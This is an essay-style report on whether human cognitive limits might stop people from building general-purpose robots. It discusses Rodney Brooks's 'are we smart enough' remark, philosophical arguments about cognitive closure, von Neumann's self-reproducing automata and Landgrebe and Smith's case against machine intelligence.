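# Whether Human Cognitive Limits Could Stop Us from Building General-Purpose Robots

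## The claim that people may not be clever enough to build general-purpose robots

In 2021 the roboticist Rodney Brooks said that "maybe we're just not smart enough to build stuff like us." Brooks had led MIT's computer science and artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He made the remark in *Rodney Brooks*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, after Fridman asked him whether machines can think, the question that opens Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Brooks answered that they certainly can, since people are machines and people think, but he called people's ability to build such machines a very different question.

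If people are not clever enough, they might never achieve one of the oldest aims of robotics, which is to build a general-purpose robot, a single machine that does most of the physical work people do. They would fail because of their own cognitive limits rather than any law of physics.

Brooks had said much the same two decades earlier. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002) he describes the human body as a machine of perhaps billions of billions of parts that interact according to physics and chemistry. In principle, then, someone could build a copy of an existing person, and the copy would think and feel. Every baby differs from everyone born before it and still grows into a person, so a small change to the copy should do no harm, and after enough small changes the machine might consist of silicon and steel. This argument extends an existence proof, evidence that something is possible because an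 instance of it already exists, from flesh to hardware. The extension is the weaker part, since nothing guarantees that the machine keeps working after every change.

Brooks raised the worry later in the same book, when he considered why robots and simulated creatures had improved and then stalled. Researchers might have had a few settings wrong, tested their systems in surroundings that were too simple, or needed faster computers. Ordinary science would solve those problems in time, without anyone being particularly brilliant. But Brooks thought it more likely that everyone was missing something about living systems, probably a piece of mathematics, which he nicknamed "the juice". He then asked whether people would ever be clever enough to understand it.

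Brooks's MIT colleague Patrick Winston liked to tell undergraduates about a pet raccoon he had as a child in Illinois, which had nimble paws and could work mechanical fasteners to get at food. Winston never thought to wonder whether raccoons might one day build a robot raccoon. Brooks suggested that people may be in the raccoon's position. He speculated that there might be a theorem, in the spirit of Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of proof, that no life form can engineer its own equal, though he granted that it was a stretch to imagine the formal statement. Someone smarter than us might still work out how we function and build a machine equal to us.

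### What a general-purpose robot would have to do

"Stuff like us" includes much that a useful robot would not need, such as emotions. A general-purpose robot is a narrower target. It is one machine that can do most of the physical tasks people do, in places nobody has prepared for it, without anyone rebuilding or reprogramming it for each task.

In *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, a New York Times profile of Brooks from December 2025, Tim Fernholz breaks down what a robot has to do to handle the laundry. It must get around one particular, oddly arranged home, collect the clothes, separate the loads and clean the lint trap. A general-purpose robot would also have to do this in homes with different floor plans and dryers, and do other chores such as the dishes.

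A factory arm could not start on a heap of dirty clothes, because its precision depends on people having arranged everything around it. Engineers fix each part in a known place, and the arm goes to that place over and over. Brooks recalled on the Lex Fridman Podcast that customers of Rethink Robotics, another company he co-founded, were used to arms that repeat a motion to within a tenth of a millimetre, and they kept asking for the same from Rethink's robots. A person fitting a part would slide it along until it touched, feel the contact and push it into place.

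iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into unprepared homes, according to Brooks's July 2026 post *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. These robots can work there because they do only one job, and that job tolerates mistakes. The original Roomba had to sell for $200, which left about 50 cents for computing, enough for a chip with 512 bytes of working memory. It moved at random, sensed only the obstacles right next to it and could get trapped in clutter, as the roboticist Hans Moravec noted in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008). Brooks stayed at iRobot for nine years after the launch, looking for the next home robot, but in 2021 the company's main product was still the vacuum cleaner.

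A robot can meet the definition without a human shape or human skill. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the robot maker Agility Robotics, told Fernholz that general-purpose robots could be valuable without matching human dexterity, the skilled handling of varied objects using touch and controlled force. This target is lower than the one Brooks had in mind when he asked whether we are smart enough, so his doubt applies to general-purpose robots only if everyday manual work depends on much of what makes people hard to copy.

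Brooks thinks robot hands would still be hard to build even if engineers had dealt with thinking. He told Fridman about watching his 16-month-old grandson walk up to a window in an unfamiliar house. The boy pushed the pane with one hand and turned the handle with the other, though he had never seen such a handle. Brooks pointed out that many-celled animals have had some 600 million years to get good at perceiving and moving. Speech is perhaps a couple of hundred thousand years old.

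### The argument in steps

Brooks asked his question and moved on. Written out as an argument, it goes like this:

1. Human minds have limits.
2. Some problems have solutions that physics permits but that lie past those limits.
3. Building a general-purpose robot may be one of those problems, and nobody can tell from here whether it is.
4. So forecasts should leave room for "never by human effort" or "far later than expected".

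Brooks uses a case from psychology to illustrate what a limit of the human mind might be like from the inside. After a brain haemorrhage, a patient known as JT could still tell colours apart and complete phrases such as "green with envy", but when psychologists asked him to name patches of colour, he got only about half of them right. He was an adult who had held a technical job, yet he couldn't relearn the names and did not improve over years of testing. Brooks wonders how many such gaps the rest of us have and fail to see because everybody has them. JT's gap came from an injury, so it is no evidence about where the limits of healthy minds fall, but it does show that a capable person can have a gap that effort and intelligence in other areas don't fill.

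The second step needs more support, because minds could have limits and still be capable of building every machine that physics allows. The best support comes from other animals. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, an essay from July 2018, Brooks writes that we would be extraordinarily surprised if a robot dolphin, designed and built by living dolphins, emerged from the ocean. Dolphins, gorillas and bonobos seem to fall below some threshold of intelligence needed for such a project, and people may too. The point is convincing for dolphins, but people have writing, mathematics and computers, and Brooks himself describes calculus as a tool that does what raw reasoning can't. A large part of the dispute is about how far such tools extend human abilities.

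In *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020), Brooks uses rockets to argue that we can't yet tell whether people are able to build human-level intelligence. An Earth with the same density but twice the diameter would have twice the surface gravity, and today's chemical rockets probably could not lift people into orbit from it. If Earth were four times as wide, chemical rockets might never be enough. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets could reach the Moon, because nobody knew how the energy of chemical reactions compares with the pull of Earth's gravity. Brooks thinks we are equally ignorant about human-level intelligence, because we don't know what the technology will look like and so can't estimate how hard it will be to develop.

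That seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it appears to. Not knowing how hard the problem is gives us no more reason to think it lies beyond our limits than to think it lies comfortably within them. The word "may" makes the third step easy to satisfy, and it makes the conclusion weak for the same reason. A forecaster could accept the conclusion while giving "never by human effort" a chance of one in a hundred or even odds, and nothing in the four steps favours either number.

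### Impossible, beyond us, or slow

Skeptics of general-purpose robots often confuse three conclusions: that nobody could ever build one, that building one is possible but beyond human ability, and that people can build one but will need a very long time.

In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks rejects the arguments of several thinkers who, as he reads them, hold that machines could never match people, even in principle. Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist, argues that human mathematicians can see truths that no computer could prove. The philosopher John Searle calls it absurd to suppose that silicon could duplicate what neurons do. Brooks replies that all such arguments end up denying that people are machines. These arguments are mostly about thought and consciousness. For laundry, the existence proof is simpler, since human hands and brains already do it.

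A problem is beyond human reach if physics allows a solution but people would not find it in any realistic time without machines that think better than they do. The "are we smart enough" remark is about whether building general-purpose robots is such a problem. The existence of human hands and brains shows that matter can do the job, but evolution produced them without any engineer who had to understand them. Their existence therefore doesn't show whether a design team could build a machine that does the same, or whether something cleverer than a design team could.

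Almost all of Brooks's public forecasts are about how slow progress will be. In the 2018 essay, a few lines after saying that people may not be clever enough, Brooks adds that he tends to believe the problem "is just really hard" and will take a hundred years or more. Later in the essay, he says hundreds of years. He compares the problem with gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists first detected in 2015. By late 2025, according to Fernholz, he was planning a book on why people won't create intelligence artificially for another 300 years. In August 2026, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimated that a typical research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that a technology needs more than fifty years of large-scale use before it reshapes the world's economy.

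His forecasts for robots follow the same pattern. He expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040, which implies that he thinks people can build them. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he also expects the dexterity of working humanoids to remain far below that of human hands beyond 2036. Even in the 2021 interview, when Fridman described a future with capable robots in homes everywhere, Brooks said he expected it to happen. He accepts that general-purpose robots may be beyond human ability, but he expects them to arrive slowly, so it is a mistake to cite him as predicting that they will never come.

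A very hard problem is easy to confuse with one beyond human ability, because decades of work without a general-purpose robot are what we would expect in either case. Success would settle the question, but no particular length of failure would. The difference between 300 years and never doesn't matter to a fifty-year-old who hopes for a robot carer in old age, but it matters a great deal for a forecast about the next few centuries.

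### The optimist's answer and the sceptic's complaint

Optimists answer that people have solved problems like this before. Engineers got from the first powered flight to the Moon within a lifetime, and artificial intelligence has had successes too. Brooks writes that very bright people have repeatedly set limits on what machines could do and then had to withdraw them. According to Brooks, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said that no machine would beat him at chess, then lost to the program MacHack in 1967. Dreyfus next said that no program would beat a nationally ranked player and, after one did, that none would beat the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

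Moravec tried to quantify the case for optimism. He conceded in Scientific American that robotics had failed almost completely to live up to the predictions of the 1950s, and he blamed weak computers. He estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to match the image processing in a human retina. Because the whole brain weighs some 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuitry, he concluded that roughly 100 trillion instructions per second should match a brain. On this basis he expected person-sized robots to be vacuuming, dusting and taking out the garbage by 2010, and a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities to exist by 2040.

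Robots were not doing the chores by the date Moravec had predicted. But he had also said it would count against him if some human or animal skill still eluded robots once their computers could match a whole brain. Brains would then have to have a fundamental ability that computers lack, and scientists would have to find it. He saw no evidence of such an ability. It sounds very like the "juice" that Brooks had bet on six years earlier.

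Sceptics complain that the optimist's answer rests only on past successes. Part of the complaint is that people read too much into demonstrations. Brooks said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a car drove itself at motorway speed in Munich in 1987, yet more than thirty years later people were still seeing a demo and deciding that the rest must be close. The complaint is stronger when the subject is human limits. Flight, the Moon landing and chess are on the optimist's list because people turned out to be able to do them. A problem past our limits would never get onto the list, however many such problems there are. The list therefore can't show that we have no limits, just as Winston's raccoon's success with fasteners didn't show that it had none.

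## Kinds of limit on what human minds can grasp

Several philosophers think biology alone is enough to show that human minds have limits, and the linguist Noam Chomsky considers this a truism. In *What Can We Understand?*, Chomsky (2014) divides open questions into problems, which human minds have the capacity to solve, and mysteries, which they don't. A rat can learn its way through many mazes, but a maze that requires a turn at each prime-numbered junction (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on) is a mystery to it. The design of the rat's mind prevents it from learning this maze, however long it practises. Chomsky suggests that a differently built intelligence might see our mysteries as we see the rat's, and wonder why we can't find the answers.

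Chomsky thinks that abilities and limits come from the same source. An embryo can become a person only because its genes keep it from becoming an insect, and without such constraints it would grow into a shapeless blob. In science, similarly, infinitely many hypotheses might fit a piece of evidence, but the human mind comes up with only a few, which the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called "admissible". This narrowing makes science possible, but it also excludes hypotheses. Chomsky says some of those may be inaccessible altogether, while others may just be too remote for us to reach in practice. The difference would matter a great deal to an engineer, because more time or better luck could lead people to an idea that is merely remote.

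The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) uses the term "epistemic boundedness" for the idea that the mind's own structure limits which problems people can solve, and so what they can know. His argument for it doesn't depend on evolution. Any mind must have some structure, because things without it, such as bricks, don't believe or learn anything. Structure restricts which beliefs a mind can have, so some truths will be unthinkable. Fodor also held that people are born with all their basic concepts, even the concept of a proton, and can make new ones only by combining them. Nothing guarantees that these inborn concepts include the ones a true science needs.

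Vlerick (2014) argues in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* that even if biology restricts the beliefs we can form, it doesn't follow that some truths are unthinkable for us. For example, one creature might locate points in space by their coordinates, while another zooms in through smaller and smaller squares of a grid. The second creature may be unable to think in coordinates, yet it can locate every point as precisely as the first. So a limit on how a mind represents things need not limit which things it can represent. Vlerick accepts that some things may still be out of our reach, but rejects the claim that some must be.

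The term "cognitive closure" comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn. *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) defines a type of mind as closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. Most closure is relative to a type of mind. For example, armadillos can't solve arithmetic problems that people can.

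McGinn applies this to consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain produces it, and asks how people could form an idea of that property. Introspection reveals their experiences, but not how those experiences depend on the brain. Looking at the brain reveals only things laid out in space, and he thinks nothing of that sort could account for an experience. Scientists often infer things they can't see, as they did with molecules, but they infer only what they need to explain their observations. McGinn thinks that explaining observations of the brain as a physical object never requires the property in question. This last step is the weakest, because physics has acquired concepts very unlike anything people perceive, and nobody can list in advance the concepts that a future science of the brain will need.

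More intelligence would not remove this kind of closure. McGinn writes that our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still be stumped if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. Brooks's worry is different, since he allowed that someone smarter might succeed.

### The argument from other animals

McGinn and Chomsky both draw on a comparison between people and other animals. Step by step, it runs as follows:

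1. Every other species has a mind that can't grasp some real things, as rats can't grasp prime numbers.
2. This is because their minds evolved, and so have particular strengths and gaps.
3. Human minds evolved too.
4. So there are probably things that people can't grasp.

This is an argument from analogy, which can be good without proving its conclusion. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (Demircioglu, 2016) compares it to the philosopher Thomas Reid's argument that other planets might have life because they resemble Earth in some ways, such as getting light from the Sun and having moons. Reid's argument gives us a reason to take that possibility seriously. Read the same way, the argument from animals supports "possibly" in its last step rather than "probably".

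Some people draw the opposite lesson from evolution. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who holds that a world in which intelligent creatures evolve must be intelligible. On the other side, it cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that our ancestors didn't have to understand the universe at large to have children, so there was no selection pressure for the brainpower needed for that understanding. Pinker's point seems more relevant to robotics, because our ancestors had to use their hands well but never had to know how they did it.

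The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel object that the analogy overlooks language. A monkey can't understand questions about electrons, let alone answer them, but people can understand the questions. Dennett asks why someone who can understand every sentence couldn't also understand the right sentences in the right order. He uses the example of the Library of Babel, an imaginary library that contains every possible book. One volume must be the best account of free will that fits into 500 pages of short English sentences, and an English speaker could read it. Kriegel goes further, claiming that understanding a question always involves understanding its possible answers. If so, nobody could state a problem without also being able to state its solution.

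Kriegel's claim is hard to reconcile with ordinary experience. McGinn points out that children can often appreciate a problem before they could formulate its solution. A five-year-old can ask why the sky is blue without being able to follow the explanation. Children can usually understand the answer when they are older, so their case shows only that people can ask a question years before they can understand its answer. In a later essay, *Interrogative Closure*, McGinn adds that there may be questions people can't ask because they lack the concepts.

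Demircioglu grants for the sake of argument that people can understand a question about anything, since they only need some way to refer to it, such as "whatever physicists call space-time", but replies that an animal can fail to grasp something in two ways. In linguistic closure, it fails because it can't understand questions about the thing. In non-linguistic closure, it would fail even if it could understand them. Language gives people a way out of linguistic closure, but the comparison with animals' non-linguistic closure still holds. Knowing what it is like to be a bat may be a human example of non-linguistic closure, since many philosophers think people can't know this even though everyone understands the question.

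The distinction is sound, but it leaves open how many animal failures have causes other than a lack of language. A rat, for example, may be unable to grasp prime numbers only because it has no numerals. If most animal failures are like this, they give us less reason to think that humans have similar limits.

Anyone can state the problem of building a general-purpose robot. Dennett's library must also contain complete instructions for building one, if such instructions exist and fit in a book. But books of that length far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Engineers might be able to understand every line of the right book and still never find or write it.

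### Whether people could explain anything

The physicist David Deutsch holds the opposite view to Chomsky's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can explain anything that has an explanation. Since the Enlightenment, they have had a method for improving explanations by proposing them, criticising them and trying again, and Deutsch sees no limit to the progress it can bring. Chomsky quotes the philosopher David Albert's summary of this view, which says that a community that has mastered the method has capacities that are "literally, mathematically, infinite" in the long run.

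Chomsky answers that something infinite can still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is in Greek, and there are infinitely many whole numbers, but pi isn't one of them. Likewise, science could keep finding better explanations forever and still leave some things unexplained.

That is a good answer to the argument from endless progress, but Deutsch's side has a better argument from the theory of computation. Unlike an adding machine, which can only add, a universal computer can run any program, so with enough time and memory it can compute whatever any other computer can. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may have closed minds, like an adding machine with its fixed abilities, while people and their tools are more like a universal computer. A person with a pencil and endless paper can carry out any program, one instruction at a time. If all minds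 are computers, that person could work through the thoughts of any mind, including one much cleverer than ours.

This needs unlimited time and memory, and people have neither. Moravec estimated that a human brain performs the equivalent of 100 trillion instructions per second, so a person who carried out one instruction every second would need about three million years to work through one second of the brain's activity. No one could wait that long for a robot, but this is only a practical limit, which more time or better tools could move.

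The argument also needs a step from computing to understanding. Many children can do long division without knowing why it works, and a person could likewise carry out the steps of a cleverer mind's thinking without understanding what it was thinking. Mathematicians have proved that a machine can run every program, but nobody has proved anything similar about understanding, and Chomsky and Deutsch disagree about whether understanding is universal in this way.

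This report counts a problem as beyond human reach if people can solve it only by simulating a better mind by hand on paper. Such a simulation could produce a working design for a robot that the person doing it didn't understand. An engineer might not mind, but the better mind would have designed the robot, and the person would only have written out the steps.

### Walls, swamps and tools

Boudry and colleagues, two philosophers and a physicist, complain that writers on cognitive closure fail to separate different kinds of limit. They distinguish, for example, between failing to represent something and failing to imagine it. A tesseract is the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can work out how many faces, edges and corners it has, but they can't picture it as they can a cube. Similarly, quantum mechanics gives physicists extremely accurate predictions about a world they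 find very hard to make sense of. Bafflement is therefore weak evidence that a correct theory is out of reach, and Boudry and colleagues think McGinn relies on it too heavily.

One of Chomsky's own historical examples fits this distinction. Newton and his critic Leibniz agreed that it was inconceivable for one body to act on another without touching it, as gravity seems to. According to Chomsky, nobody solved that problem, and scientists gave up on making the world itself intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. He sees this as a lasting human limit, and perhaps it is, but it has hardly hindered engineers. They can use Newton's equations to plan a flight to the Moon without being able to imagine how the Earth pulls on a spacecraft.

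Boudry and colleagues also ask whether the supposed limits apply to the brain alone or to a brain with tools. People can't see ultraviolet light, but instruments can turn it into something they can see. No scientist could model the climate unaided, but scientists can do it together with mathematics and computers. Vlerick discusses McGinn's remark that people walk easily and swim with effort but shouldn't even attempt to fly, a limit that people have overcome with aeroplanes.

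McGinn could reply that tools add power but not the new kinds of thought that some questions require. Vlerick answers with an example from the history of physics. Immanuel Kant argued that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as absolute and independent of each other. Einstein, drawing on mathematics and the work of earlier scientists, came to conceive of them differently. A philosopher in Kant's day could have presented relativity as a clear case of closure.

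Boudry and colleagues make the same point with a story about alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens notice that human brains evolved among medium-sized objects that move slowly in weak gravity, and conclude that people will never understand curved space-time. Human biology has changed little since then, yet physicists now understand curved space-time well enough for satellite navigation to depend on it. The story is a good reason not to infer a species' limits from its brain alone, but it isn't evidence that there are no limits, because Boudry and colleagues chose a subject that people went on to master.

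If people do have cognitive limits, Boudry and colleagues expect them to be more like a swamp than a wall. Each step of research would take more effort than the last, but no step would be impossible. Max Planck, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, also thought that every advance in science makes the task harder. Limits of this kind would mean that general-purpose robots arrive far later than expected, whereas a wall would mean that human effort never produces them.

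Boudry and colleagues then try to shift the burden of proof by arguing that anyone who calls something a mystery should show that no possible combination of tools, including ones not yet invented, would bring people closer to a solution. No one could show that. The demand is reasonable for McGinn, who says flatly that human intelligence will never solve the mind–body problem, but much less so for Brooks, who said only "maybe". Boudry and colleagues themselves grant that nobody can completely rule out an abrupt end to human inquiry.

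The philosophical debate is mostly about missing concepts, but *Epistemic boundedness* (1993), a reply to Fodor, adds other limits. A mind might have all the concepts it needs but be unable to combine them (a limit of syntax), never think of the right hypothesis (abduction), or run out of memory while working through it (implementation). Writing things down helps with limits on memory, as when doing a long sum, but it wouldn't help a creature that couldn't form the concept of a number.

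### Ideas that nobody has had yet

People can also fail because they lack an idea they would easily understand if somebody explained it. In *The relationship between matter and life*, a *Nature* article, Brooks (2001) gives the reasoning behind his later bet on "the juice". He considers four explanations for why AI and artificial life (the simulation of processes such as evolution and growth) had fallen short of real organisms.

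Brooks doubted that a few wrong settings were to blame, because somebody would have stumbled on a much better combination by then, and others would have analysed it and made rapid progress. He also thought it unlikely that, across so many different aspects of biology, researchers had all the right ideas but had never put enough of them into one model.

A lack of computing power was more plausible, because it had already held back chess programs. MacHack used the essential ideas in the 1960s but could consider only a few thousand moves per second. By 1997, Deep Blue was considering 200 million. It still had no stage for planning strategy, but its greater speed let it play as though it had a plan, which surprised Garry Kasparov, the world champion it defeated.

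The remaining explanation was that researchers were missing an idea. Brooks compared this to simulating elastic objects without knowing about mass. The objects would seem to fall correctly, but their collisions would be wrong, and adjusting the other settings wouldn't fix them.

The missing element might be a new ingredient of living things, which Brooks called "new stuff". He cited Penrose's suggestion that consciousness depends on quantum effects in nerve cells, and the philosopher David Chalmers's suggestion that it requires a new fundamental property of nature. The missing element might instead be only mathematics. Researchers had tried several candidates, including chaos theory and catastrophe theory, without the improvement they hoped for.

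To show what a missing piece of mathematics could be like, Brooks imagines a society that has been isolated for a hundred years and never invented computers. Its scientists find a working one. They could attach probes and look for correlations between signals and events elsewhere in the machine, much as neuroscientists have done with electrodes in animals. Brooks strongly suspects that they would have to reinvent the idea of computation before they could explain what the machine was doing. Computation would not be too hard for them to understand, though. He thinks a good mathematician from the late nineteenth century could have understood it after a few days' instruction, without the shock that quantum mechanics would have given a physicist.

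For the isolated society, computation is an unconceived idea, one that nobody there has had but that people could understand once someone did. Prime numbers are inconceivable to a rat, which would learn nothing about them from a few days' instruction. People can tell the two kinds of idea apart by explaining the idea and seeing whether anyone follows, but only after somebody has had it. Until then, the isolated scientists can't tell whether they are one insight away from an explanation or will never have one. In *The Deep Question*, an interview with the website Edge, Brooks acknowledged the same uncertainty about his own search for a missing framework, saying that the question "may not have an answer."

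Later progress in computer vision counts against part of his diagnosis. In the Nature article, Brooks proposed that vision might need a new organising principle, and that finding it would let researchers build systems that recognise objects in general and separate them from their background. He thought smaller fixes, such as giving neural networks five layers instead of the then-standard three, were unlikely to be enough. Researchers have since taught networks to do both tasks, largely by using many more layers, far more training images and much faster computers. They also needed some new techniques, but nothing on the scale of the notion of computation. The long stall in vision was therefore mostly due to practical limits, even though one of the field's leading figures had suspected a missing idea.

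### What carries over to engineering

Philosophers argued for closure with problems such as consciousness and free will in mind. People want an explanation of these that removes their puzzlement, and nobody can test a theory of free will by building it and seeing whether it works. Engineers, however, can test a robot whose design they only half understand. They can put it in a house it has never been in, give it a basket of dirty laundry and count the clothes it damages.

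McGinn's argument doesn't transfer to robots, because it relies on the claim that nobody can observe consciousness by looking at a brain, whereas engineers can measure how hard a gripper squeezes or where a sleeve is. Vlerick also describes a later theory of McGinn's, that people understand things by breaking them down into basic elements that combine according to laws. McGinn thinks we can't understand consciousness because it can't be built up from parts in that way. Machines are built from parts, so if he is right about how people think, engineering should be one of the things they are best at.

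The general argument from animals still applies, since it makes no assumptions about the subject matter, but it is less worrying when solutions can be tested. Even a rat that can't grasp prime numbers might get through a particular prime-number maze by trying different turns and remembering which ones worked. If someone then made the maze longer, the rat would be lost, because it had memorized the turns without learning the rule behind them.

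A general-purpose robot's problem is like the longer maze, because the robot has to work in homes where nobody has tested it. Engineers can solve this by correcting its mistakes in one house after another only if those corrections also make it work in new houses. The robot itself needs something that serves the same purpose as the rule, but its makers may not need to know what that is, since people have often built things that worked before they could explain them.

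Testing also has a practical limit. A design with 100 yes-or-no choices has more than a million trillion trillion versions, and a laboratory that tested a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Trial and error is feasible only if small improvements in a design produce small improvements in what the robot can do, so that engineers know which changes to keep. If designs that are almost right fail as badly as random ones, engineers need an idea of where to look, possibly one that nobody has had yet. Practical limits and unconceived ideas are therefore more plausible obstacles to a general-purpose robot than closure, and people have overcome both before.

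## Whether a mind can build something as complex as itself

Machines like us might be a special case, because we would be no more complex than the machines we were building. People credit the physicist Emerson Pugh with the remark that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. His son George Pugh printed the remark in *The Biological Origin of Human Values* (1977).

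Pugh's remark lacks a step it would need to be a proof. A simpler brain would belong to a simpler thinker, but that rules out any brain understanding itself only if the difficulty of understanding a brain exceeds that brain's abilities at every level of complexity. Pugh gave no reason to expect that.

People can understand a complicated system without holding all its parts in mind at once. This weakens one possible reason for thinking a mind can't build something as complex as itself, which is that a brain would need a complete picture of itself, with room left over for thinking about it. No engineer can picture the billions of transistors in a modern computer chip. Engineers learn how one transistor works, how a few of them make a circuit that adds two digits, and how to treat that circuit as a single part of something larger. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*,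 borrows another example from the physicist Frank Wilczek. A hot-air balloonist could in principle describe the balloon atom by atom, but most of that information would only distract from flying it.

The brain may allow similar shortcuts. It has roughly 100 trillion connections, so a list with one byte for each would fill 100 terabytes, while the human genome fits into less than one gigabyte. The genome doesn't fully explain a brain, because growing one also takes a working cell and years of experience. But its small size shows that a brain can grow without instructions that list every connection.

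Pugh could still be right if brains can't be usefully summarized at any level, so that every detail matters. We would have to study brains to find that out, because reasoning about simplicity can't settle it. Even then, people might be able to build general-purpose robots without understanding the brain. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who pointed out that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

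In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gives a more careful version of the worry. He suggests that our brains might just happen to be too weak to understand themselves, though he sees no fundamental reason for this like the one Gödel found for the limits of proof. A giraffe's brain works on much the same principles as ours, yet a giraffe is far from intelligent enough to understand them. People may also fall slightly short, or they may be intelligent enough, and more intelligent beings might find the principles completely clear.

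Hofstadter's giraffe and Pugh's remark conflict. For Pugh, a cleverer thinker has a more complex mind to understand. But if giraffes, people and cleverer beings all run on the same principles, those principles don't get harder as the thinker gets cleverer, and a clever enough thinker will understand them. Hofstadter's worry is therefore about human minds in particular, like Brooks's worry about the raccoon, and it leaves open whether we are clever enough.

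### Machines that build more complex machines

Brooks speculated that there might be a theorem that no life form can engineer its equal. The mathematician John von Neumann had settled part of that question in the 1940s. Arthur Burks edited and completed his work as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

A parent need not be more complex than its offspring, since living things have offspring as complex as themselves and have produced far more complex descendants over the course of evolution. Von Neumann started from a reason to expect machines to get simpler with each generation. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus the equipment to carry out the description, so the parent should be more complicated than the child. This is true of a machine tool and the parts it stamps out.

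His solution has three working parts:

1. A constructor reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from parts lying around it.
2. A copier duplicates any description without interpreting it.
3. A controller has the constructor build the machine and the copier copy the description, then attaches the copy to the new machine.

D denotes these three parts together, and d(X) denotes the description of a machine X. If D carries d(D), it builds another D, copies d(D) and attaches the copy to the new D, so the new machine is identical to the original.

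Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine uses the machine's description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as a text to copy. The description therefore does not have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end. Biologists later found that cells use DNA both as instructions and as a text to copy.

A small change makes the child more complex than the parent. Let F be any additional machine, and let D carry the description of D and F together:

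D + d(D + F) builds D + F + d(D + F)

The child has everything the parent has, and F as well. Von Neumann concluded that there is a threshold of complexity below which machines can build only simpler machines, and above which they can build their equals or superiors. He admitted that his notion of complexity was vague, but counting parts is enough in this example. He worked out the details for an imaginary grid of cells, each with 29 possible states, rather than for physical parts.

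This disproves any general law that a builder can't construct its equal. But the parent in the example didn't invent F. It followed a description, just as raccoons produce new raccoons without being able to design one. The theorem leaves open who can come up with the description, and coming up with it is the hard part of engineering.

### Whether minds are too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think that nobody can write such a description for a mind. They made the case at length in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). In outline, it goes like this:

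1. Engineers need a mathematical model of whatever a computer is to do, because computers can only run such models.
2. Minds are complex systems, and so are the surroundings they have to deal with.
3. Mathematics can't model complex systems well enough.
4. So nobody can engineer a machine with a mind like ours.

Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, concluded that people can't engineer even the intelligence of an insect. They used a definition of intelligence from Brooks's early work, which requires a robot to move around in changing surroundings and sense them well enough to stay alive and reproduce. A general-purpose robot doesn't have to reproduce, but it does have to cope with changing surroundings, so their argument would apply to it too.

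"Complex" has a technical meaning here. In a complex system, new variables keep appearing, as when a child learns to walk and can suddenly behave in ways that nobody had to consider before. An engine or a missile is complicated but not complex, because engineers can describe it with a fixed set of variables. Complex systems also behave differently in different settings. Landgrebe and Smith's example is a housefly, whose flight becomes erratic when it is caught behind a window pane.

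Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put most weight on a third property of complex systems, that they are non-ergodic. In an ergodic system, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic system with a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss together multiply a player's wealth by 0.9, so nearly everyone who keeps playing loses about 5% a round.

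Machine learning has a related problem. A program that learns from examples is statistically guaranteed to do well on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the examples, with each kind of case as common as it was there. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this guarantee never holds because people and their surroundings keep producing new kinds of case.

The gamble shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model, since a single multiplication gives the typical player's outcome. Landgrebe and Smith grant that real complex systems are much less regular, but then something other than non-ergodicity must put those systems beyond mathematics. Losing a guarantee also doesn't mean failing. People who learned to drive in one town usually manage in another, though nothing guarantees that they will.

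Rapaport, a computer scientist, makes the more basic objection that "mathematics can't model complex systems" could mean either that no known method works or that no method could ever work. Only the second would make intelligent machines impossible. Alan Turing proved a claim of the second kind when he showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof. According to Rapaport, they rely on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to rule out the revolution in mathematics that would be needed. He also points out that the textbook they use as their authority on complex systems describes those systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them.

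Landgrebe and Smith claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence, which would apply to any builder, human or not. Yet in 2026 they wrote that they don't think the human mind can create the mathematics needed, either alone or with the help of learning algorithms. If that is the obstacle, they are back to Brooks's question of whether we are smart enough, and a more intelligent builder might succeed. Rapaport calls this an appeal to "an unargued limitation on human intellectual abilities".

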